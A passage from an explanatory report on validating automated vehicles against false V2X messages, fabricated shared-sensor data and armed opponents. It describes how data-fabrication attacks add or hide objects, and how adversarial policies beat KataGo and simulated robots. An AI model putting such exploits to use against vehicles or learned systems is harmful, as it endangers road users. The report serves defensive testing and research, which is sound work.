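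| 15 | Shared plans | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 25 | Constant speed | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 25 | Shared plans | 6.2 | 1.6 |

The success rate for lane changes rose from 57% to 85% in lighter traffic. For denser traffic, the paper reports a rise from 41% to 79%, but the counts in the table give a starting rate of about 50%. Most of the improvement came from cars no longer attempting lane changes that were going to fail. The number of completed lane changes rose by only 7% in lighter traffic and 22% in denser traffic.

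These results concern efficiency more than safety, because an abandoned lane change isn't a crash. They are also close to a best case. The simulator computed the "shared" plans with the same model that moved the vehicles, so cars nearly always followed their plans. It also did this for every vehicle up to 500 metres ahead, which in effect assumed that all of them had working radios.

### Why low uptake limits the benefit

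Two vehicles can exchange direct messages only if both have a radio. If 20% of vehicles have one, and they mix at random, both vehicles are equipped in only 4% of pairs (0.2 × 0.2), although an equipped vehicle can communicate with one in five of the vehicles it meets. At 50% uptake, 25% of pairs can exchange messages, and half of all pairs can do so at 71% uptake.

Lane changes on the simulated motorway would be worse affected. At the lower density, about 22 vehicles occupy the three lanes within 500 metres ahead. With 20% uptake, a car would receive plans from four or five of them. Even with 95% uptake, the chance that all 22 are equipped is only about one in three. Plans from only some of the vehicles may still help, but the simulation didn't measure how much.

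Roadside equipment avoids part of the problem. Connected Automated Driving's *Status-sharing cooperation* describes a device at a crosswalk that warns nearby vehicles of an approaching pedestrian. The pedestrian doesn't need a radio, so at 20% uptake, 20% of vehicles would benefit instead of 4%. Correa, Alms and colleagues, in *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers in Connected and Automated Driving*, proposed a similar role for roadside equipment in ETSI's manoeuvre-coordination service. Equipped vehicles can also report unequipped ones that their sensors detect, which is called collaborative perception.

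The largest markets have taken different approaches to V2X radios. In the United States, NHTSA proposed in 2017 to require them in new cars and withdrew the proposal in 2023. The communications regulator adopted rules in 2024 for a cellular form of the technology. In Europe, Volkswagen led adoption by fitting a Wi-Fi-based form to the Golf from about 2020. China chose the cellular form and in 2024 selected 20 cities and city groups for pilots that link vehicles with roadside equipment. Wi-Fi-based and cellular radios can't exchange messages directly, so even fewer pairs of vehicles could communicate in a market that used both.

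### What a signature proves

Anyone with a suitable transmitter could send a V2X message, so receivers need to know who is entitled to. The standard IEEE 1609.2 defines signed messages and the certificates that go with them. The usual arrangement works in four steps:

1. An authority enrols a vehicle's radio unit and issues it a long-term certificate.
2. The unit uses this certificate to obtain a supply of short-lived ones, which don't identify the vehicle.
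3. The unit signs each message with a secret key that matches one of the short-lived certificates. It switches certificates regularly, so that nobody can easily follow the car from its messages.
4. The receiver checks that the signature fits the message, that a trusted authority issued the certificate, and that the certificate is still valid.

If all the checks succeed, they show that an enrolled unit sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) stress in *VeReMi* that the content may still be wrong. A unit still signs its messages when its satellite receiver is faulty and gives the wrong position, or when its owner has tampered with the data that reaches it. An armed opponent who captured an equipped vehicle would also have its valid certificates.

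Short-lived certificates protect privacy but make deception easier, because a unit that holds 20 certificates valid at the same time can appear to be 20 vehicles. A receiver that counts senders might then detect a traffic jam where there is only one parked car.

### Checking whether a message is plausible

Misbehaviour detection means finding messages that are correctly signed but false, whether because of a fault or an attack. A receiver can check a message against the laws of motion, the sender's earlier messages, its own sensor data and reports from other vehicles.

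Van der Heijden and colleagues created the VeReMi dataset from 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg to compare such methods. In each simulation, some vehicles sent false positions, and the dataset records which ones. The researchers then tried four simple checks.

| Check | What it flags | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reception range | A claimed position too far away for the radio to reach | Misses false positions nearby |
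| Sudden appearance | An unknown sender whose first message comes from close by | Poor against almost every attack |
| Speed | Movement between two messages that doesn't match the claimed speed | Misses a position shifted by a constant amount |
| Distance moved | A sender that hardly moves | Flags honest cars in queues |

The constant shift shows why no single check is enough. A car that always reports itself 292 metres from its true position still appears to move at the right speed, so it passes the speed check. The range check catches it only if the shift puts the reported position beyond radio range.

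The speed check also produces false alarms when honest drivers brake. Suppose a car slows steadily from 14 to 8 metres per second between two messages sent a second apart. It covers 11 metres in that second, so its average speed is 11 metres per second, but its latest message gives 8. The difference of 3 exceeds 2.5, the strictest threshold the researchers tried. A looser threshold would accept the honest car's message, but also some false ones.

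The receiver's own sensors provide a stronger check. If a message places the oncoming car 240 metres away and the lidar detects it at 90 metres, the message is wrong. But this check is unavailable when a lorry hides the oncoming car, which is when a message would be most useful.

Attacks in the *VeReMi NextGen* dataset (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) are harder to detect than those in its predecessor, *VeReMi Extension*. The dataset simulates the German city of Ingolstadt with cautious, normal and aggressive drivers, and its 15 attacks include feigned braking and reversed headings. Training and testing use separate areas of the map, so that a detector can't succeed by memorising a road layout.

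Real messages also arrive incomplete. Sedar and Kalalas (2026) trained a detector that looks at a series of messages instead of judging each one alone (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*). When 20% of the data was missing at random, it classified 82% of cases correctly for one type of false position and 92% for another. It handled ordinary gaps better than a standard machine-learning method, but was highly vulnerable to an attacker who hid false values in those gaps. Its performance with random losses therefore does not predict how it would perform against someone who knows how it works.

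### Why most alarms can be false

If false messages are rare, as they probably are, even a very accurate detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 is false, and that a detector catches 99% of false messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of true ones. In a million messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 false ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 true ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

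The same detector looks almost perfect on a dataset with many attackers.

| Share of messages that are false | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1% |

The public datasets are near the top of this table. According to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024), 30% of the vehicles in the VeReMi data misbehave. The share is 20% in *VeReMi NextGen*. *VeReMi_Extension*, which combines the logs into one table, has about 3.2 million records, of which 59% are normal. Sedar and Kalalas's scores for the first type of false position are possible only if more than 60% of the cases in that test were false. Developers need many examples of attacks to train a detector, but the alarm rates on such data don't carry over to a road.

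In the busiest VeReMi traffic, a vehicle received about ten messages a second. At that rate, the detector in the example would raise about 36 false alarms an hour and three or four correct ones. A car that braked at every alarm would endanger the vehicles behind it.

If errors were independent, waiting for a second alarm about the same sender would cut the chance of a false alarm to one in a million, and 99% of double alarms would be right. But errors are often related. A car with a badly calibrated sensor, for example, may fail the same check with every message. Van der Heijden and colleagues found that the false alarms of some checks fell mainly on certain receiving vehicles, which suggests that location and traffic affect them. Double alarms would therefore be right less than 99% of the time, and measuring how much less requires data from real traffic.

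### False objects in shared sensor data

Collaborative perception makes checking harder, because a vehicle can transmit false information about others as well as about itself. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied a vehicle that sent false data to make a non-existent car appear in another vehicle's perception, or a real one disappear.

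The attacks' success depended on what the vehicles shared. When they shared raw lidar data, or the partly processed data inside a detection network, the attacks worked in 86% to 99% of simulated scenarios. When they shared only lists of detected objects, adding a false car worked 99% of the time, but hiding a real one worked only 0.3% of the time. This is because a vehicle that adds others' lists to its own keeps whatever its own sensors have found, whereas sharing raw or partly processed data lets one vehicle's data influence how the receiving vehicle interprets its own.

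In the proposed defence, each vehicle divides the surrounding road into free, occupied and unknown areas and shares that map. The receiver looks for places that one vehicle reports as free and another as occupied. It also compares the combined map with its list of detected objects. An object listed in a free area may be false, and an occupied area with no listed object may contain a real vehicle. If the receiver's own map conflicts with another, it relies on its own.

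The process takes 92 milliseconds, so it finishes before the next lidar scan. According to the paper's abstract, the defence detects 91.5% of attacks with 3% false alarms, but in the detailed results it detects 81% to 84% of the new attacks, with 2% to 6% false alarms. If one check in 10,000 involved an attack, and a detector caught 83% of attacks with 2% false alarms, about 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. Over 80% of the false alarms concerned places more than 60 metres from any honest vehicle, so ignoring distant alarms would remove many of them.

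Zhang and colleagues also used recordings from three real cars at a test site in Michigan. In one scenario, the dishonest vehicle hid a car that was approaching from behind as the victim pulled out, and the driving software reported a collision. The defence gave a warning 2.1 seconds beforehand. In the other scenarios, it warned at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. With the braking figures from the European cut-in rule, a car closing at 50 km/h can avoid a collision with 1.5 seconds' warning if it starts braking immediately.

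The defence works only if at least one honest, equipped vehicle can see the place in question. The simulated scenarios had three to five connected vehicles. If four other vehicles can see the spot on a real road and 20% of vehicles are equipped, the chance that at least one of the four can contribute is 59%. Low uptake therefore makes false messages harder to detect, as well as reducing the benefit of true ones.

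Later work has improved both attacks and defences. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) does not assume that any vehicle is trustworthy. On simulated lidar data, its method needed an average of 2.5 checks per scan, compared with about 7 for two earlier methods. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) presents an attack that slightly changes the positions of objects, evades anomaly detection and adapts to the victim's expected movements. It also proposes a defence that is better at finding such small changes because it examines individual objects.

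### Reports and revocation

A receiver that discards a false message protects only itself. To protect others, it can send a report to a misbehaviour authority, which collects reports from many vehicles and decides whether to act. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of vehicle makers, suppliers and research organisations, surveys European projects on this system in *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021).

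If the authority concludes that a unit is faulty or is being used to send false messages, it can revoke the unit's certificates. Other vehicles receive a list of revoked certificates and ignore messages signed with them. The unit also gets no new short-lived certificates. Because the unit changes certificates to protect its owner's privacy, the authority needs a way to link them that ordinary receivers must not have.

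The authority can't act on every report. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day and raised 36 false alarms an hour, it would receive 36 million mistaken reports daily. Requiring reports from several vehicles would help, but a dishonest sender could still file false reports about cars that had sent correct messages, an attack known as bad-mouthing. A sender with many valid certificates could also appear to be several independent witnesses.

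The French project that developed one such system tested the on-board checks in simulation, on the bench and on roads, but tested the central authority's methods only in simulation. Revocation comes too late for the first vehicle that receives a false message, so that vehicle still needs a safe way to respond by itself.

### What to do with a message that can't be verified

In a cautious design, a message can make a car more careful but never less careful. If a message reports an oncoming car hidden behind the lorry, the turning car waits. If it reports that the road behind the lorry is clear, the car still waits until its own sensors confirm this. A false message can delay the car but can't make it pull out in front of someone.

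The standards don't require this rule. SAE's definitions say only that a vehicle may use a status message together with its own sensor data. According to Connected Automated Driving's *CDA cooperation classes*, how a message affects driving depends on its type and on the other information the vehicle uses. The vehicle's maker decides how much weight to give a message.

Agreement seeking depends to some extent on breaking the rule. In the simulated lane changes, a car started a manoeuvre that would have been blocked if the other car hadn't agreed to slow. A maker can keep most of the protection by treating the agreement as a reason to prepare. For a left turn, the car could edge forward after the oncoming car agrees to yield, and complete the turn only once its sensors show the other car slowing. This takes perhaps a second longer, but it also protects against an honest sender that changes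 its plan, which a signature can't do.

Added caution also has drawbacks. In another Michigan scenario, a dishonest vehicle reported a nonexistent car on a crossing path, and the automated car stopped at a green light to let it pass. Someone could use this to stop a robotaxi, as people have done with traffic cones, without standing in front of its cameras. A sudden stop could also cause a rear-end crash like the ones with the two motorcycles.

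The vehicle can limit this harm by responding gently at first. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h and receives an unverified warning of a stopped car 60 metres ahead, round a bend. If it brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds, it slows to about 36 km/h and covers 24 metres. Its braking distance at 6 m/s² falls from 16 metres to 8. The vehicle can then stop comfortably if a stopped car comes into view, while a false warning delays the passengers by a second or two.

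This response has to be tested in closed loop, for the same reason that a planner does. Van der Heijden and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset can test detection but not what a vehicle does after an alarm. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a simulator-based framework that records the messages, the vehicle's decisions and the resulting traffic together. For the bend, such a test should include runs with a true warning, a false warning and no warning, each with another vehicle close behind.

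## Road-traffic assumptions that fail against an armed opponent

A false radio message is only one way to exploit an automated vehicle's reliance on other people. Every method described so far makes assumptions about those people that mostly hold in ordinary traffic. Suppose instead that an army uses an ADS to drive an uncrewed supply truck along public roads to a forward base, and an armed opponent wants to destroy or delay it.

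### Eight assumptions about other people

Nearly every method assumes that other road users want to avoid a collision. The proof behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety covers an oncoming car only if its driver brakes, and a planner that edges forward relies on most drivers preferring to slow down. An armed opponent may want the collision. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), The New York Times reported that operators directed the drone to the station and its onboard AI then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks. No following distance protects a truck from a machine that keeps steering towards it, and establishing that the attacker is to blame doesn't prevent the collision.

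Makers also treat other people's behaviour as unrelated to the vehicle's weaknesses. If a truck misjudges one kind of approach in 10,000, and ordinary drivers approach it more or less at random, it makes the mistake once in 10,000 encounters, and a test of 3,000 random approaches would miss the fault about three times in four. An opponent who has found the right approach can use it every time. Opponents can skip some of the search, because the published European cut-in limit shows how late a car must swerve in before the vehicle is no longer required to avoid it.

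Traffic rules make behaviour easier to predict. A prediction model can expect oncoming cars to keep to their lanes, and engineers can shrink a reachable set by removing illegal moves. The law of war leaves much more room for deception. It forbids fighters to pose as civilians in order to attack, but allows decoys, camouflage and feints. An automated truck remains predictable to its opponent because its makers designed it to drive consistently. Weapons with a fixed kind of target have the same problem. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* mentions the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. An opponent who knows this can switch off the radar or set up a cheap transmitter somewhere else.

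Developers can observe road users at length before deployment. Waymo has recorded hundreds of thousands of hours of traffic, but no army has a comparable record of an enemy's ambushes. An enemy who suspects that someone is recording also has a reason to hold back the best tactics or stage misleading ones. Meanwhile, the enemy may be able to watch the automated truck on every trip.

Approval rules let makers exclude acts that nobody could reasonably foresee. Against an armed opponent, the limit on which acts to consider must come from what the opponent's equipment can do. In the left-turn example, the oncoming car could reach the crossing point in 3.8 seconds, or 5.4 if it obeyed the speed limit. Only the shorter time is relevant to an attack. A truck that plans for the shorter time will wait longer at every junction, which helps an opponent who only wants to delay it.

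Stopping is a reasonable minimal risk condition on a city street, even though people have used traffic cones to make automated vehicles stop. A supply truck that stops where an opponent has placed cones becomes a stationary target and, on a narrow road, blocks the vehicles behind it.

Makers rely on patching a fault before it does much more harm. Zoox, for example, updated its fleet within nine days of its Las Vegas crash. If ordinary traffic triggers a fault once in 100,000 encounters, a fleet with 10,000 encounters a day will see it about once every ten days, so a nine-day repair allows roughly one more occurrence. An opponent who can trigger the fault at will and takes part in 5% of encounters could cause it 4,500 times in those nine days. The trucks may also be out of radio contact when the patch is ready.

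Finally, V2X designs assume that most messages are honest. The earlier calculations treated false messages as a small, steady share of the total. An opponent with captured radios could send no false messages for months, then send every message the truck receives at one junction. A rule that accepts whatever most senders report would fail there, and the risk would not be visible beforehand in the low average rate of false messages.

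| Assumption | Where road validation uses it | What an opponent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Others want to avoid a collision | Proofs, planners that negotiate, crash rates | Ram the vehicle, or use its caution against it |
| Their behaviour doesn't depend on the system's weaknesses | Random sampling, crash-rate estimates | Repeat the one approach that works |
| Shared rules make them legible | Prediction models, legal reachable sets | Obey the rules until the moment of attack |
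| Developers can observe them at length first | Recorded traffic, conformal margins | Hide tactics, or stage false ones |
| Unforeseeable acts may be excluded | Approval scenarios, assumed braking limits | Act just outside the limits |
| Stopping is safe | Minimal risk condition | Make the vehicle stop in a chosen place |
| A patch arrives before the next exploit | Recalls, monitoring in service | Use the fault on the whole fleet at once |
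| Most messages are honest | V2X, shared sensor data | Control every message at one junction |

### How an average can hide a weakness

The second assumption does the most damage when it fails, because it is the one that lets a maker treat good results among ordinary people as a sign of general strength. Let $w(\pi, o)$ be the average result of a policy $\pi$ against an opponent $o$, and let $D$ be the mix of opponents that the system ordinarily meets. Tests in ordinary traffic, and matches against ordinary players, estimate

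$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\left[w(\pi, o)\right]$$

An opponent who searches for weaknesses pushes the result towards

$$\min_{o}\; w(\pi, o)$$

A player's minimum score across opponents can't be higher than its average score, but the average places no limit on how much lower the minimum is. In rock-paper-scissors, one player might pick each move a third of the time, while another picks rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Over many rounds, they break even against each other and against opponents who choose at random, so their scores in these matches don't reveal which player is easier to beat. Someone who always plays paper breaks even with the first player, but beats the second in half the rounds and loses a quarter.

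Experiments with learned policies have found much larger gaps. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used games between two simulated robots with arms and legs. The original players had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, against random older versions of their opponents. The researchers then stopped each player's learning and trained a new opponent solely to beat it, using less than 3% as much training. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the new one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in positions that made the runner stumble. A runner that couldn't see its opponent's position did far better against this blocker but worse against an ordinary one.

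Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Their trained adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that amateur players easily beat the same adversary. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to escape.

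The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. An opponent might likewise need a computer and a captured truck to find a weakness, but once it was found, ordinary soldiers could exploit it, perhaps even against vehicles from another manufacturer.

### Attempts at defence

The natural defence is to train the system against the attack. When Gleave and colleagues did this, the player learned to beat the adversary it had trained with, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat it again. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's core weakness persisted in versions trained to resist it. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tried three defences for Go programs: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these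 stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary, and most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared programs that play the card game Legends of Code and Magic. The programs were closely matched against each other, but 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The paper attributes this gap to adding search, in which the program looks ahead through possible moves during play instead of relying only on what it learned beforehand. So some defences do help, and comparing programs head to head is a poor way to find them. However, the paper trained only one such opponent per defence, and another training run might have produced a stronger one.

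*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an attacker that removes some of a player's options, mostly in simplified versions of poker. Choosing which options to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random in a game with 50 possible situations, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Players did not recover with more training. The supply truck loses options in the same way when something blocks a road. Fallen trees block roads regardless of the truck's route, whereas an opponent would block only the exit that the truck needs.

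Unlike traffic, all of these are games that one side wins and the other loses. If an engineer trains a simulated driver only to make an automated car do badly, the driver will ram it, and the test reveals little. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows the problem in a game where agents collect coins. An ordinary adversary sabotaged the game by collecting nothing, so every player it faced scored zero. The paper's alternative requires the adversary to keep playing sensibly for itself. This kind of adversary exposed one player's assumption that the two would always pass each other clockwise. When the adversary passed on the other side, each waited for the other to move. The paper also found that training against such adversaries made players harder to exploit.

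For a robotaxi, the more informative test uses a sensible adversary, which drives awkwardly but still tries to avoid a crash, as a difficult driver on the road would. Makers of a military truck also need to test against drivers who ram it. They would then have to decide what the opponent is willing to lose, since it may risk a cheap drone more readily than a trained driver.

The experiments probably exaggerate how easily a real opponent could find such a weakness. The researchers could play millions of games against a system that didn't change, whereas a truck on a supply route offers perhaps a few encounters a day. But an opponent who learns from each attempt needs far fewer attempts than random testing does. Suppose the truck fails only when the angle, speed and timing of an approach each take one particular value out of 20, which gives 8,000 combinations. If the truck hesitates visibly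 whenever one of the three is right, an opponent can adjust them one at a time and needs at most 60 attempts.

### What military policy requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive behind American policy on autonomous weapons, requires testing to give enough confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes failures an enemy causes through jamming, false signals or decoys. A car maker would usually class these as attacks and analyse them separately.

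Several of its rules bear directly on the eight assumptions:

- Senior officials must review an approved weapon again if the countermeasures they expect from an adversary change substantially.
- Before troops receive the weapon, tests must have shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.
- Someone has to monitor the weapon in use and identify changes that call for more testing.
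- If a weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must break off or ask an operator.

The last of these is the closest equivalent to a minimal risk condition, and an opponent who can delay the weapon can trigger it. The directive seems to allow for this, since it states that reducing failures doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Never engaging would be the military equivalent of the freezing robot problem.

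"Realistic and practicable", like "reasonably foreseeable" in the road rules, requires somebody to decide what to leave out, in this case which countermeasures. It is a better limit for an armed opponent because it depends on what the opponent can do instead of what a decent driver would do. It is still a judgement, though, and the opponent has every reason to use the countermeasures that were left out.

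The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles such as the supply truck. The truck would come under the Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which requires testers to withhold some data from the developers so that nobody can tune a system to the test. The withheld data must include unfamiliar examples. Survivability testing must include attempts to deceive the AI, corrupt its training data and probe it for information. After deployment, testers are to support monitoring and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

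Withheld data prevents makers from tuning a vehicle to a published catalogue, but the test is still open-loop because the data does not change in response to what the vehicle does. Testing the vehicle against an opponent who reacts to it requires a live or simulated opponent.

The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind most of the game-playing programs that the adversaries beat, until testing procedures for it mature. A truck whose driving policy came from self-play, like the one Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained, would therefore fall outside both documents. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing does cover such a truck, but its guidance is not binding. The guidebook acknowledges that few proven techniques exist for testing exploitable vulnerabilities, and warns that an autonomous system may lack the "sanity check" that a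 human operator would traditionally apply to suspicious information.

Allied policy is less specific. Under the American directive, AI should have well-defined uses and be tested within them throughout its life, and NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle in almost the same words. This resembles validation inside an operational design domain and works well as long as the system stays within its defined uses, but an opponent will try to push it outside them.

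In June 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. An analyst at Just Security argued that its definitions need tightening, for example on how closely an operator must specify a group of targets before a weapon pursues them. The military had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the revised doctrine as saying that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

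The Pentagon also wants to test faster. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that it launched Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, and that it will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand. The office in charge can influence testing priorities across the services, according to a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a separate memorandum on counter-drone systems tells approvers to reuse other services' test results for the same threat, and to grant interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk.

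Testing a system in combat produces evidence that no laboratory can, because combat is the only test in which the opponent is certain to be real. It also lets the opponent learn about the system. A system that performs well in its first month has done so against people who hadn't yet studied it, and the Go results suggest that this is a poor guide to its performance in the sixth month. Reusing test results for "the same threat" has a similar limit, because the threat may change once the enemy has seen the system at work.

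The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that programme offices start talking with testers and operators early and continue to do so, which may include sharing models of the threat. It adds that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. Tran and colleagues found the same for forecasts in traffic.

### Does experience with cars help?

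Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot who has advised NHTSA, is the best-known advocate of learning from self-driving cars. Her 2017 paper on AI and warfare for the think tank Chatham House used driverless cars to explain how autonomous machines perceive and reason, and why uncertainty is hard for them. In a 2023 article for IEEE Spectrum, she drew wider lessons from the cars' failures, including that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer and that AI needs constant maintenance as the world changes.

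The crash reports support her argument. Uber's software changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg, and an update to Waymo's forecasts caused its cars to pass stopped school buses. Both faults occurred without an enemy, and a military vehicle could have them too.

The doubters also have a strong case. Jack Shanahan's remark about the adversary's vote applies to every row of the table above. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, for example, would be useless for predicting the truck's losses on a contested road, because it is an average over people who mostly wanted to get past the car safely.

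The two sides are mostly talking about different things. Experience with cars is a good guide to how an autonomous vehicle can fail, but a poor guide to how often a military one will. The comparison is also less one-sided than the doubters suggest, because an army may accept losses that no city would. An empty truck that gets through nine times in ten could be a success if the alternative is a truck with two soldiers in it. But the truck still has to be as safe for civilians on the same road as any other automated vehicle.

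### What carries over

Stating assumptions explicitly is even more useful against an opponent. If a proof depends on the car in front braking at no more than 8 m/s², testers know to try harder braking first. For the truck, the assumptions would cover how fast attackers' vehicles can go, how many there might be and whether their drivers expect to survive. Each assumption needs a reason based on the opponent's means and a calculation of what happens if it is wrong.

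Closed-loop tests can still be used for an armed opponent if testers replace some of the simulated agents with learners that train against the system. Training a full adversary is slow. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a quicker method, MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which a policy does badly, needs no training and works with any policy design. Testers would have to repeat the search after every update to the system. They should also report how extensively they searched, because a result such as "no failure in ten million adversarial encounters" measures search effort and doesn't give a probability of failure in war.

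The guidebook recommends safety cases, which it calls assurance cases, for this purpose. A road safety case can rest partly on facts that change slowly, such as which gaps in traffic drivers accept at a junction. A military one would need an expiry condition for each claim about the opponent, so that a claim that assumed the opponent would not use a tactic is withdrawn once that tactic is observed. The directive's rule on changed countermeasures does something like this for the approval as a whole.

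Monitoring can show that somebody is causing a military fleet's failures, which it rarely has to do for a robotaxi company. If ordinary traffic triggers a fault once in ten days on average, the fault would appear three times in one day by chance on only about one day in 6,500, so seeing this suggests a deliberate cause. The commander could then pull the trucks off the affected route before anyone understands the fault. Jamming weakens this method, because a truck that can't report its failure looks the same as one with a broken radio.

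### A safety layer that an opponent can provoke

Many automated vehicles have a last-moment safety layer, a simple system that watches for an imminent collision and overrides the main planner, usually by braking. The guidebook calls this general approach runtime assurance. If the layer has its own sensors and ignores the planner's forecasts, an opponent who pretends to be about to yield can fool the planner without fooling the layer. Similarly, the runner that couldn't see its opponent couldn't be made to fall by the opponent's strange postures.

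The layer's simplicity also makes it easy to trigger on purpose. If it brakes whenever the time to collision falls below a fixed threshold, someone can stop the truck with a cheap drone or a cardboard box on a string. Even without an opponent, Cruise's reflexive planner braked during a left turn, leaving the car in the path of an oncoming driver, who hit it.

Some invented costs show what the truck is up against. Each figure is the truck's average loss when its safety layer detects an obstacle.

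| | The obstacle is real | The obstacle is a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| The truck stops | 0 | 20 |
| The truck drives on | 100 | 0 |

On an ordinary road nearly every obstacle is real, so a truck that always stops loses almost nothing. An opponent who knows that the truck always stops will use only decoys, and the truck will lose 20 each time. If the truck never stopped, the opponent would use real obstacles, and the truck would lose 100 each time. The truck's best strategy is to stop at random, with probability 5/6, which makes its average loss about 16.7 whatever the opponent chooses.

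That saves little, and one time in six the truck would drive into a real obstacle, which on a public road might be a child. Always stopping is therefore the better rule wherever civilians may be present, and the truck then loses only what it loses from a needless stop. Designers can reduce that loss by having the truck slow early and gently, as with an unverified radio warning, keep enough distance from the vehicle behind, and reverse out once it has stopped. If these measures cut the loss from 20 to 5, the opponent gains only 5 from each decoy. Testers can measure the effect by having a team throw decoys at the truck and timing how long it takes to get moving again.
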